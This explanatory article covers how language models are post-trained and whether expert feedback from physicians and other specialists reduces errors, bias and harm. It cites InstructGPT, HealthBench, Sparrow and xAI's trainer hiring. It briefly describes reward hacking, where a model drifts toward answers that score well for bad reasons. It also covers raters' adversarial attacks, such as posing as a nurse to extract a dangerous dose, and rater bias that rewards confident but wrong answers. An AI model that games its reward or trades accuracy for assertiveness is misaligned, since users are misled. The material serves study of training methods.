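# Expert human feedback in training AI tutors and agents, and whether it reduces bias and harm

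## How do people train a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies build one in two phases. During pre-training, the program learns to predict text by processing an enormous body of writing. During post-training, which is everything after that, developers adjust the program so that it answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Trainers do much of the human work in post-training. Companies pay them to write, rate, correct or attack a model's answers so that the model can learn from the result. Some trainers are crowdworkers, who are hired for general tasks and need no subject qualification. Others are expert trainers, such as physicians, teachers or lawyers, whom companies choose for their professional knowledge. Recruiting experts has become a business, and The Star's *The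 work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models.

It is hard to tell whether this expert work makes models more accurate, less harmful and less biased, because the effect of experts' feedback is easy to confuse with that of crowdworkers' feedback or of post-training as a whole. Post-training also includes a good deal of data that no person wrote or judged.

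### Learning to predict text

Pre-training works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numerical weights that determine its output, to reduce the prediction error. Türkoğlu (2026) explains in *Large Language Models* that the model writes new text by adding one token and then predicting the next from the extended text.

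This procedure does not favor true or useful text over any other kind. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI, points out that the internet contains plenty of harmful, untrue and unhelpful writing, and that a program that predicts such writing well can also produce it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues wrote in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

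Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference post-training makes with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a strong pre-trained model, supplied George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations and an international convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through post-training, gave Bush's name and dates in office, then stopped. Both models produced the right name, but the pre-trained model continued the text as a web page might instead of treating it as a question.

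A pretrained language model learns both good and bad answers, and post-training has to select which ones it gives. There are reasons to want the model to know both. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should be able to recognize the misconception, but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Similarly, a coding assistant needs to know common programming mistakes in order to correct them, but its own code should resemble the rarer good code in its training data.

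### One question through post-training

Suppose a parent types, "My daughter has a temperature of 39 °C. What should I do?" A pre-trained model might continue with sound pediatric advice, a folk remedy, or a question from another parent, as on a forum page.

Developers usually begin with a demonstration, which is an answer that a trainer writes for the model to imitate. Here the trainer might ask how old the girl is, explain that a baby under three months with such a temperature needs a doctor the same day, and list the warning signs in an older child. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to predict that answer token by token. The calculation is the same as in pre-training, but every example is now a question or instruction followed by a good response, with special markers separating the two. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts at this step, and a team of about 40 contractors,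 to train InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose three-step recipe became standard.

Next, the fine-tuned model generates two answers to the parent, A and B, and a trainer marks the better one. The result is a preference pair, which Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, write as just a prompt, two responses and a binary label. Comparing answers is faster than writing them because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. OpenAI made the process faster still by having trainers rank between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of four yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36.

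Trainers cannot sit beside the model and judge every answer it produces in training, so developers build a substitute. A reward model is a language model altered to output one number, a score, for any prompt and answer. It learns its scores from the preference pairs by way of the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical account of choice. The account gives each answer a hidden strength p, and the chance that a judge picks A over B is A's share of the total, p_A / (p_A + p_B). If each strength is the exponential of a score r, dividing top and bottom by exp(r_A) gives the usual form:

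P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Say the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The gap is 1 and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the predicted chance that a trainer prefers A is 1/1.37, or about 73%. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the predicted chance. A score therefore has no meaning by itself, and a high score doesn't show that the medical advice is correct.

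Training adjusts the reward model until the formula gives high probability to the choices trainers made. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the trainer chose A and the reward model scored A one point higher than B, the penalty is about 0.31. If it scored B one point higher, the penalty is about 1.31, and the correction is larger. This method assumes that answers sit on a single scale of quality, which is a convenient approximation. Lambert notes that people's measured preferences can be inconsistent (A over B, B over C, yet C over A), and that a single number compresses many separate considerations.

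The last step is reinforcement learning, and the whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The language model writes a new answer to the parent, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts and no human labels in this step, so the trainers' judgment affected the language model only through the reward model.

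That indirectness creates a danger. The reward model is reliable only for answers like those the trainers compared, and a model under pressure to score well can drift toward odd answers that score highly for bad reasons. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, normally the one that supervised fine-tuning produced. For one answer the quantity to maximize is roughly:

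score − β × ln(probability under the current model / probability under the starting model)

The average of the logarithm over the model's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The number β sets how strongly the model is penalized for drifting from its starting point. Suppose an answer scores 3 and training has made it 20 times as likely as it was at the start. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the score after the penalty is about 2.7 if β is 0.1 and about 0 if β is 1. Rafailov and colleagues give a second reason for the penalty, which is that it preserves variety and stops the model from collapsing into one high-scoring reply. Without it, a model might learn to send every parent to the emergency room if that advice scored well.

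### The shorter route

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains on the same preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the objective just described, score minus drift penalty. That objective has a known best solution, which multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(score/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Rearranging that equation gives an answer's implied score, which is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability for the answer to the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for A and B, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one score from the other.

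The remaining formula for P(A preferred to B) contains only the model in training and the starting model, so developers can fit it directly to the trainers' choices. At first the two models are identical and the formula gives 50%. If training doubles the probability of the better fever answer and halves that of the worse one, the formula gives about 53% when β is 0.1. Each update makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the change is larger when the model still ranks the pair in the wrong order.

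With DPO, developers don't have to generate and score new answers during training. In one summarization test that Türkoğlu reports, a GPT-4 judge gave DPO a win rate of about 61%, against 57% for the standard reinforcement learning algorithm. However, the original experiments only tested models of up to six billion parameters, and Lambert judges that reinforcement learning still wins out despite its greater cost and complexity.

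Many developers now use both. *WildTrace* (2026) names supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three main parts of a modern recipe. The open models OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 were trained with them in that order, and their reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. This kind of training can involve little human judgment. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the DPO data for OLMo 3 included 125,000 pairs that a GPT model had judged and another 125,000 that came from a rule of thumb. Ratings, critiques or corrections from a model instead of a person are called AI feedback.

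The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as a continuing process in which developers keep revising the preference data, safety policies and reward models. The share of computation used after pre-training has also grown. OpenAI's largest InstructGPT model took about 65 units of computation for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pre-train the underlying model. Lambert puts the figure at about 5% for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and expects it to keep rising.

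### What trainers supply

Demonstrations and comparisons are the best-known forms of feedback, but trainers supply at least six kinds of material, and each one leaves something out.

- A demonstration carries a complete answer, with its facts, order, tone and length. It shows one good response among many possible ones, gives no example of what to avoid, and does not mark which of its features matter.
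- Comparisons carry an ordering. They omit the reason for the choice and, in their simplest form, its strength. Some companies collect finer judgments, on a scale of up to eight points from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and then reduce them to a plain A or B to train the reward model.
- With an edit, the trainer rewrites part of the model's own answer. The change pinpoints the fault and supplies a replacement. The trainer's reason stays unstated, so a corrected dose and a smoother phrase can look like the same sort of change.
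- A written critique gives the reason in words: "This never asks the child's age." It may not include a better answer, and developers still have to convert the prose into something a model can train on.
- Rubrics are lists of criteria with points, written for one task. A rubric for the fever question might award five points for asking the child's age and deduct two for recommending aspirin. It makes the standard explicit and reusable (developers can also use the total as a training reward), but it is blind to any fault that its writer did not foresee, and someone or something has to apply it.
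- Deliberate attacks are prompts that a trainer designs to draw out a bad answer, for instance by posing as a nurse to get a dangerous dose. A successful attack exposes a weakness. It does not supply the right response, and it is a poor guide to how often ordinary users would meet the problem.

The information missing from comparisons matters most, because so much training has relied on them. Suppose answer A is brief and asks the girl's age, while answer B is longer and kinder but recommends a cold bath, which doctors advise against. A physician picks A, but the record doesn't show whether the reason was the question about age, the bath, the length or the tone. A reward model has to infer the reason from patterns across thousands of other pairs, and if shorter answers happened to win in most of them, it may learn to reward brevity. A crowdworker who knew nothing about cold baths might have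 picked B for its kinder tone, and that record would look just as valid as the physician's.

Even a careful choice shows only which answer the trainer thinks is better. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is often incorrect, because both answers may be wrong and the label then marks the less wrong one. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the method, calls preference feedback a very sparse signal for this reason. Written feedback is more informative, and *Bridging the Gap* (2023), an earlier survey, recommends it where developers need to know what is wrong with an answer or how to improve it. *RLHF Deciphered* cites a finding that trainers need about three times as long to write feedback as to state a preference. The survey considers this modest for the extra detail, but the added time is a real expense when the trainer is an expert paid a professional's hourly rate.

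### Tutors, agents and kinds of failure

The phrase "AI tutor" has two meanings. xAI, the company behind the Grok models, uses it as a job title. Its advertisement *AI Tutor* (2026) offers humanities specialists in the United States $35 to $75 an hour to flag errors that sound confident, write exemplary answers and critiques, and help design rubrics. In schools, an AI tutor is software. In its press release *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools*, the British government promises schools one-to-one learning tools, developed with teachers, by the end of 2027. From here on, "AI tutor" means a language model that teaches students, and "trainers" means the people who help to train it. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor.

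Harmful output, following the definition used by Ouyang and colleagues, is text that could cause physical, psychological or social harm to people, or damage to the environment. Overt (or explicit) bias is prejudice that appears when a prompt names a group or asks the model about it directly. Covert (or implicit) bias appears only indirectly, for instance in a model's reactions to a dialect or in the words it associates with a group. Inter-rater agreement is how often two trainers give the same answer the same judgment. The InstructGPT trainers, who had passed a screening test, agreed about 73% of the time, while random choices between two answers would agree half the time.

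## What do experts add that raw text and ordinary raters do not?

OpenAI trained InstructGPT with feedback from crowdworkers, so the results show what ordinary human feedback adds to a model trained only on text. There is much less evidence on whether physicians or lawyers would have added more.

### Ordinary feedback and raw text

OpenAI started from GPT-3, which had only been pre-trained, in versions of 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. It hired trainers through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Ouyang and colleagues looked for people who were good at spotting harmful text and sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. They didn't select for a profession, and they generally told trainers to skip evaluations that required expertise they lacked. Most trainers were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast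 Asia, and more than 96% of the data was in English.

The trainers agreed with one another 73% of the time, about the same as researchers had on an earlier summarization project. A second group, who took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77% of the time. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one person judge each set of answers, so the data did not show which choices another trainer would have disputed.

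In the best-known result, trainers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, trainers chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, give or take three points. That share fell to 71% when OpenAI gave GPT-3 a prompt containing examples of instructions and good responses. A well-written prompt could therefore do some of what the feedback did, which suggests that GPT-3 already had much of the necessary ability but seldom used it without such a prompt. Training on demonstrations alone worked better than prompting, and adding comparisons and reinforcement learning worked better still.

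To test whether any extra training on questions and answers would have worked as well, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks with written instructions, using about a million examples from each. Trainers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time, although InstructGPT had learned from human feedback on fewer than 50,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this partly to the choice of tasks. Academic datasets favor tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of requests from OpenAI's customers, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

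InstructGPT may simply have learned the tastes of the people who graded it, since the same trainers did most of the evaluation. But the second group of trainers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. OpenAI also split its trainers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of trainers in those four groups 72.4% of the time and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time. The small drop makes it unlikely that InstructGPT had only picked up personal quirks, but it doesn't rule out tastes shared by contractors from the same two suppliers.

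InstructGPT reduced invented facts most clearly on tasks where an answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarizing a supplied article. On these tasks, GPT-3 made something up in 41% of its answers and InstructGPT in 21%. A crowdworker can catch this kind of error by reading the article, without outside knowledge of the subject.

The gain was smaller on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. In the first version of their paper, Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. They changed this to "more often" in the conference version later that year, and thanked two of the test's creators for pointing out that its automatic scoring overstated the gains. Human graders found a small but significant improvement, except in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which did slightly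 worse than a GPT-3 of the same size, even though trainers had preferred its answers to those of a much larger model.

The toxicity results depended on the instructions. OpenAI gave the models openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text fragments that can lead to offensive continuations. When the prompt also asked for a respectful answer, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. The feedback had mainly made the model better at following instructions. OpenAI had asked trainers to prioritize helpfulness to the user when they produced training data, and to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. The model trained only on demonstrations was the least toxic, but trainers ranked its answers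 lowest in this test, possibly because many were very short or degenerate.

InstructGPT was about as biased as GPT-3 on two tests, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs. Both use pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "his" or "her" in a sentence about a nurse. The researchers measured how evenly a model divided its probability between the two sentences, using entropy, which is 1 bit for an even split and about 0.47 for a 90–10 split. Lower entropy counts as more bias, and InstructGPT's entropy fell when OpenAI told it to be respectful. This measure is flawed because confident choices count as bias even when they don't follow a stereotype, and the researchers could not find a clear pattern. Trainers also marked answers to customers' prompts when the answers denigrated a protected group, but such answers were too rare to show a difference between models.

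Reinforcement learning also lowered scores on several public tests of reading comprehension, common-sense completion and translation from French to English, though mixing some of the original pre-training text back in recovered most of the loss. The model learned to hedge, too. When asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, then listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this came partly from their instruction to reward answers that admit uncertainty. An expert following the same instruction might have taught the model the same habit, although a physicist would presumably have noticed that the result is fairly predictable.

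### Do experts judge better than crowdworkers?

A direct test would have experts and crowdworkers judge the same answers, train one model on each set of judgments, and compare the models on questions neither group had seen. Such controlled comparisons are rare. Recent studies mostly compare the judgments themselves, and those that train models vary something other than the raters' expertise.

The sharpest contrast in judgments comes from SummEval, a test for which experts and crowdworkers separately rated the same machine-written summaries. Their ratings were almost uncorrelated. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), a language model's scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers', where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. A weak model alone does not explain this gap, because a panel of three experts predicted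 the crowdworkers' ratings no better and a model 64 times larger did not close it.

This is because experts' ratings varied with the program that wrote the summary, so better summarizers got higher scores, while crowdworkers' ratings varied mostly with the article being summarized. Preference comparisons would remove part of this problem, because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt and the article's effect cancels out. But if most of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings came from the article, removing that variation would leave little information about which summary was better.

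*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares crowdworkers with experts on each criterion, apparently using the same ratings. Its agreement scores are corrected for chance, so 1 means full agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative score means worse than chance. The crowdworkers' agreement with the experts was 0.02 on coherence, 0.06 on coverage of the relevant points, −0.35 on consistency with the article, and −0.39 on fluency. The crowdworkers barely distinguished between the four criteria, which suggests that they formed one general impression of each summary and repeated it. Google's Gemma 3 model reached 0.65 with the same experts on consistency, but both language models in the study had negative agreement with the experts on fluency.

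That particular crowd did poorly, but these figures don't isolate the effect of knowledge. Experts may also have read more carefully, understood the instructions differently or had more practice. For some questions, a panel of experts is the wrong standard. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of how researchers measure agreement, concludes that domain experts are often essential for material such as legal text because they can apply specialized concepts consistently. For offensiveness and other contested matters, it finds mixed or crowdsourced groups valuable because their disagreement may reflect real differences between people rather than mistakes. It also notes that experts disagree among themselves, for example when they read medical images.

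Emotional support falls somewhere between these cases, because a reply can please the person who receives it and still be poor practice. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), lay raters and clinically trained raters judged how far replies soothed the user, reframed the problem or endorsed what the user had said. Agreement between pairs of lay raters ranged from 0.08 to 0.27 across the three qualities. Agreement among the clinically trained raters was lowest on endorsement, at 0.40. However, the study used different statistics for the two groups, and the plausible range for the experts' 0.40 was 0.04 to 0.64. The results are modest evidence that clinical training makes judgments more consistent, though consistent judgments can still be wrong.

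Better instructions can increase agreement among the same raters. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of how well reward models judge answers to questions about images, researchers paid subject experts $250 an hour and had three of them assess each answer. All three agreed about correctness on 61% of answers at first, and on 75% after the researchers improved the instructions.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to training. The same trainers labeled three similar sets of preference pairs, but what they could consult varied between sets. The researchers then trained a reward model on each set. The starting reward model averaged 71.0 points across a range of tests.

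| What trainers had in front of them | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| Conversation and two answers only | 71.4 |
| The same, plus notes on the task and a guideline for each pair | 72.1 |
| The full procedure, with search engines and other AI models | 74.2 |

The first gain, 0.4 points, is too small to mean much, because the three sets of data differed by up to 0.6 points before anyone relabeled them. The last gain, 3.2 points, is well above that. Under the full procedure, trainers had to check facts with a search engine and have an AI model run any code to see whether it worked, but they remained responsible for the verdict. Careful checking therefore produced a much better reward model than the same people's unaided reading did. The experiment shows that looking things up can provide part of what one might pay an expert for. It did not test expertise, so it leaves open whether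 a specialist with the same tools would have done even better.

The quality of the labels also mattered, not just the number. When Liu and colleagues added 12 million preference pairs without checking them, the resulting reward model was no better than the one they had started from. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) surveys the field and reaches a similar view. It reports that automatic judges already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, and that only the highest-quality human annotations can improve them further. This weakens the case for more crowdwork on questions with a right answer, but it doesn't show that every expert's label is good enough to improve them.

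*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) gives another reason to think that experts may add more by improving answers than by choosing between them. In its experiments on several tasks, results depended mainly on the quality of the preferred answer and comparatively little on the quality of the rejected one. If a physician only picks the less bad of two poor answers, the model still learns from a poor example, whereas correcting the answer gives it a better one. The same reasoning applies to teachers who edit an AI tutor's replies. It assumes, however, that the expert can still find something to correct.

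### When physicians could no longer improve the answers

OpenAI's medical test HealthBench, released in May 2025, consists of 5,000 conversations between a model and a patient or clinician, and the model has to write the next reply. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* describes the conversations as partly synthetic and partly produced by people trying to make models fail. A group of 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries wrote the 48,562 grading criteria, each for a specific conversation.

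According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), a criterion might require a reply to include a particular fact or avoid technical jargon. Another model, GPT-4.1, checks whether the reply meets each criterion, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. For example, if the rubric for a question about a feverish child gives five points for asking her age, three for listing warning signs and two for plain language, a reply that does everything except list the warning signs scores 7 out of 10, or 0.70.

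OpenAI also had physicians write replies, with and without a model's answers to work from. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians could improve the answers of models from September 2024 by editing them. The replies that physicians wrote without help scored lowest. By April 2025, the unedited answers of o3 and GPT-4.1 outscored physicians, and a course-site summary of the test, *HealthBench*, adds that physicians could not improve the newer models' answers. The best OpenAI score on the test nearly doubled, from 0.32 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to 0.60 for o3.

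A physician's edit could fail to raise the score for reasons that have little to do with medicine. If a physician cut a long answer to the two sentences a worried parent needs, the shorter version might lose points for everything it left out. OpenAI acknowledges that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies, so the test may favor a skill that models have been trained in far more. GPT-4.1 also graded all the answers, including its own. OpenAI found that the model's grading agreed with physicians' judgments about as much as physicians agreed with each other, which is reassuring about the grading in general but less so about the grading of its own answers.

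HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026, tests models on questions that clinicians ask in their work. Physicians wrote both the conversations and the grading rubrics. Three or more physicians wrote and revised each rubric in three phases, according to the abstract reproduced on the website Wizwand. OpenAI chose the 525 cases from 15,079 candidates, deliberately including difficult ones at about 3.5 times their rate in the pool. In about a third of the cases, physicians were trying to expose a model's weaknesses.

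For comparison, OpenAI asked physicians to answer questions in their own specialty. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool* reports that they had unlimited time and web access. Their answers scored 43.7, while GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for medical professionals.

Most of the 15-point difference came from the product. GPT-5.4 on its own scored 48.1, only 4.4 points above the physicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro roughly matched the physicians at 43.8, and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 36.1. ChatGPT for Clinicians can search millions of peer-reviewed sources, which may explain some of its lead, but The Decoder says it is unclear how much came from the clinical setup and how much from the design of the test.

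Physicians still have something to teach a model, despite these scores. Physicians working alone wrote answers that earned less than half of the available points, and the model did better, but groups of physicians had set the standards used to score both. The score of 59.0 would have no medical meaning if physicians had not decided that a reply must mention a drug interaction or ask about pregnancy. Models are now better than physicians at writing a complete answer from scratch, at least in this format, but OpenAI still depends on physicians to recognize what a good answer needs, which is a different ability.

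OpenAI has reorganized much of its medical feedback so that physicians' comments become rubrics and other evaluation criteria. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, identifying missing context, excessive confidence or a failure to send someone to a doctor. A physician can now help define a fault that researchers look for in thousands of answers, where before they corrected one answer at a time. This is a good use of scarce expertise if the criterion is right, but a mistaken criterion affects just as many answers.

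The most serious objection is that OpenAI built both tests and reported that its own models did best on them. It has published the data for others to use, and it points to outside medical evaluations in which its models also rank near the top. OpenAI favored questions that were hard for its own recent models, which should have put them at a disadvantage, but the conversations took place in ChatGPT for Clinicians, the same product that ranked first. An automatic grader may also favor a longer answer that happens to touch on more criteria. *InclusionMed* (2026), which uses HealthBench Professional alongside other medical tests, notes that its standard scoring adjusts for length.

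A later OpenAI evaluation used physicians instead of an automatic grader. Physicians wrote replies to representative health conversations, again with unlimited time and the internet but no AI. A separate panel of physicians then compared those replies with ones from several generations of models, reviewing 3,500 responses. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, above the physicians on every criterion, and found that it less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for necessary context. This addresses the objection about automatic grading, but the evaluation still measures the quality of written replies, not what happens to patients, and OpenAI designed this comparison too.

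These results also don't show how much the physicians' feedback contributed to the improvement. OpenAI credits both better models in general and the physicians' work, but its announcement gives no results for a version of GPT-5.5 Instant trained without that work. Before launching ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI also had doctors try it in 6,924 conversations from their everyday work, and they rated 99.6% of responses safe and accurate, or all but about 28. That is encouraging for the product, but we can't tell how much of it is due to expert feedback rather than a stronger underlying model or a better search tool.

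### What one company paid for

Companies that train models have private results on what helps, so their hiring is some evidence of what they believe. The most visible change was at xAI, which laid off at least 500 of the people who trained Grok in September 2025, according to a Business Insider report cited in Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025). NDTV's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off 500 Employees Tasked With Training Grok* put this at about a third of a team of 1,500. xAI told staff in an email, quoted in Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025), that it no longer needed most of its generalists.

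At the same time, xAI announced that it would increase its number of specialists tenfold, in fields including science, medicine and finance. It wrote that specialists were "adding huge value" but gave no figures. By March 2026 it was advertising for portfolio managers, traders and credit analysts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026). It was also looking for accountants and comedians. Unlike xAI, its rivals typically get this work from contractors at outside firms.

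On June 3, Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that xAI had paused its hiring of specialists. The surrounding events don't support the conclusion that expert feedback had stopped being useful. Bhowmik (2026), in *Elon Musk’s xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok ‘AI Tutors’*, described the pause as temporary and linked it to staffing problems and reorganization. Within days, Liang (2026), in *xAI recruits Chinese AI tutors in push into China*, reported that xAI was recruiting Chinese trainers. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) then reported that the training team had a new head and still included hundreds of experts.

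xAI's *Onboarding & Training Specialist* (2026), a job listing from July, sought someone to prepare new trainers for work, partly so that the team could "scale rapidly". It seems more likely that xAI was about to resume hiring than that it was giving up on human feedback. Even if xAI had a lasting preference for specialists, that would be weak evidence that they make Grok more accurate or less biased, since a company may hire bankers because it wants to sell software to banks.

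xAI's parent company, SpaceX, may also have found a source of expertise that requires no extra trainers. In August 2026 Elon Musk told SpaceX employees that Grok would learn from internal company data, including their own work, as Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026) reported. An engineer's finished design can contain a great deal of professional knowledge. Unlike a trainer's correction, it doesn't show the model which of its own answers was wrong.

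## Can trainers catch false answers?

Crowdworkers' feedback roughly halved the rate at which InstructGPT invented facts, but only on tasks where the prompt contained the text to check against. Most questions don't include such a text, so the trainer has to find out what is true before judging the answer. A trainer who skips that work may teach the model to give answers that merely sound right.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

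Suppose a model tells the feverish girl's parent, "Viruses cause most fevers like this. Paracetamol can bring her temperature down, and a cold bath will speed that up." Checking this answer carefully takes four steps.

1. The trainer splits the answer into claims that could be true or false independently. There are three here: one about viruses, one about paracetamol and one about the bath.
2. The trainer looks for a reliable source on each claim, such as a health service's page on fever in children, and reads enough of it to see whether it supports the claim as worded.
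3. The trainer marks each claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved, and corrects the false one. In this case the cold bath comes out.
4. Developers turn the result into training data. The corrected answer can serve as a demonstration. The original and the correction also form a preference pair that differs in a single sentence.

Each step can go wrong. Splitting an answer into claims reveals false statements but not omissions, so an answer that should include a question about the girl's age, but doesn't, would pass this check. The search may turn up a parenting forum that recommends cold baths. A crowdworker may find a sound medical page and not realize that its advice applies only to adults. If the trainer misses the error, the answer enters the training data as a good one, and the model learns to repeat the error.

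Trainers also have little time. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to check facts with Wikipedia or Google and paid them £0.60 for each pair of answers. Median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes on each pair, while also looking for several other kinds of error.

### Sparrow and its evidence

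Having the model find the source can save time. DeepMind tried this with Sparrow, a chatbot described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022). Sparrow was built on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. It could search Google and base its reply on a passage of up to 500 characters from one of the results. Raters saw the passage next to the reply.

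In the main task, raters compared four replies, two with evidence and two without. They noted whether each reply was plausible and whether the evidence supported it, then picked the best. Their answers were used to train a reward model for general quality. In another task, raters saw one of Sparrow's 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", tried to make the chatbot break it, then judged whether it had. These judgments were used to train a second reward model, which estimated the chance that a reply broke a given rule. Sparrow was then trained by reinforcement learning, using scores from both models.

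The raters agreed with each other more when the questions were narrow. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.53 when they judged conversations for specific harms, compared with 0.37 when they judged the same conversations for general harmfulness.

When Sparrow gave evidence with an answer, raters judged the answer plausible and supported 78% of the time, compared with 61% for a version of Chinchilla that always searched but was guided only by a prompt. When people deliberately tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule, it did so in 8% of conversations. Training did not help with the rules on medical advice, legal advice, stereotypes, insults and microaggressions. Glaese and colleagues suspected that Sparrow often found convincing web pages to support a medical answer or even a stereotype, since they had not blocked forums. They had also collected less data on these rules to spare the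 raters distress.

A supported answer can still be false if its source is wrong, and the researchers conceded that raters often lacked the knowledge to tell whether evidence backed a statement. Some of the researchers therefore checked the claims in 200 ordinary conversations against outside sources. They rated 82% of Sparrow's replies true or mostly true, compared with 63% for prompted Chinchilla without search. This is a substantial gain, though the people who built the system also graded it. The two systems also differed in both search and training, so the comparison doesn't establish how much the raters contributed.

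Reinforcement learning made Sparrow slightly more biased. Glaese and colleagues used a score that runs from −1, for answers that always contradict a stereotype, to 1, for answers that always follow one. The score rose from 0.06 to 0.10 on Winogender and from 0.05 to 0.10 on the ambiguous questions in BBQ, a test about people from different social groups. The right answer to those ambiguous questions is "I don't know", and the model was less likely to give it after training. Raters who see one reply at a time can reject an openly prejudiced remark, but they cannot notice a slight bias across thousands of acceptable replies.

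### Confidence passes for accuracy

Tone influences raters even when they can use a search engine. Hosking and colleagues gave several models hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive when answering the same kinds of request. Crowdworkers marked the answers for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300. The table gives the share of answers that each group marked as containing a factual error.

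| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained the most errors, yet crowdworkers reported the fewest in them. The researchers found about eleven times as many faulty answers as the crowdworkers did among the assertive answers, and less than twice as many among the cautious ones. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims, which partly explains their lower error rate. The researchers also knew what they were testing for, so their marks are not a perfect standard. But it would take a large bias in their checking to make their error counts rise with assertiveness while the crowdworkers' counts fell.

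A separate set of raters gave each answer an overall score, the kind of judgment usually used to train a reward model. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. Good answers may sound more assertive, so this doesn't prove that tone earned the higher scores. But a reward model trained on such data could still learn to score confident answers higher. Hosking and colleagues found a hint of this in Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF and sounded more assertive than other models whose answers were rated equally good.

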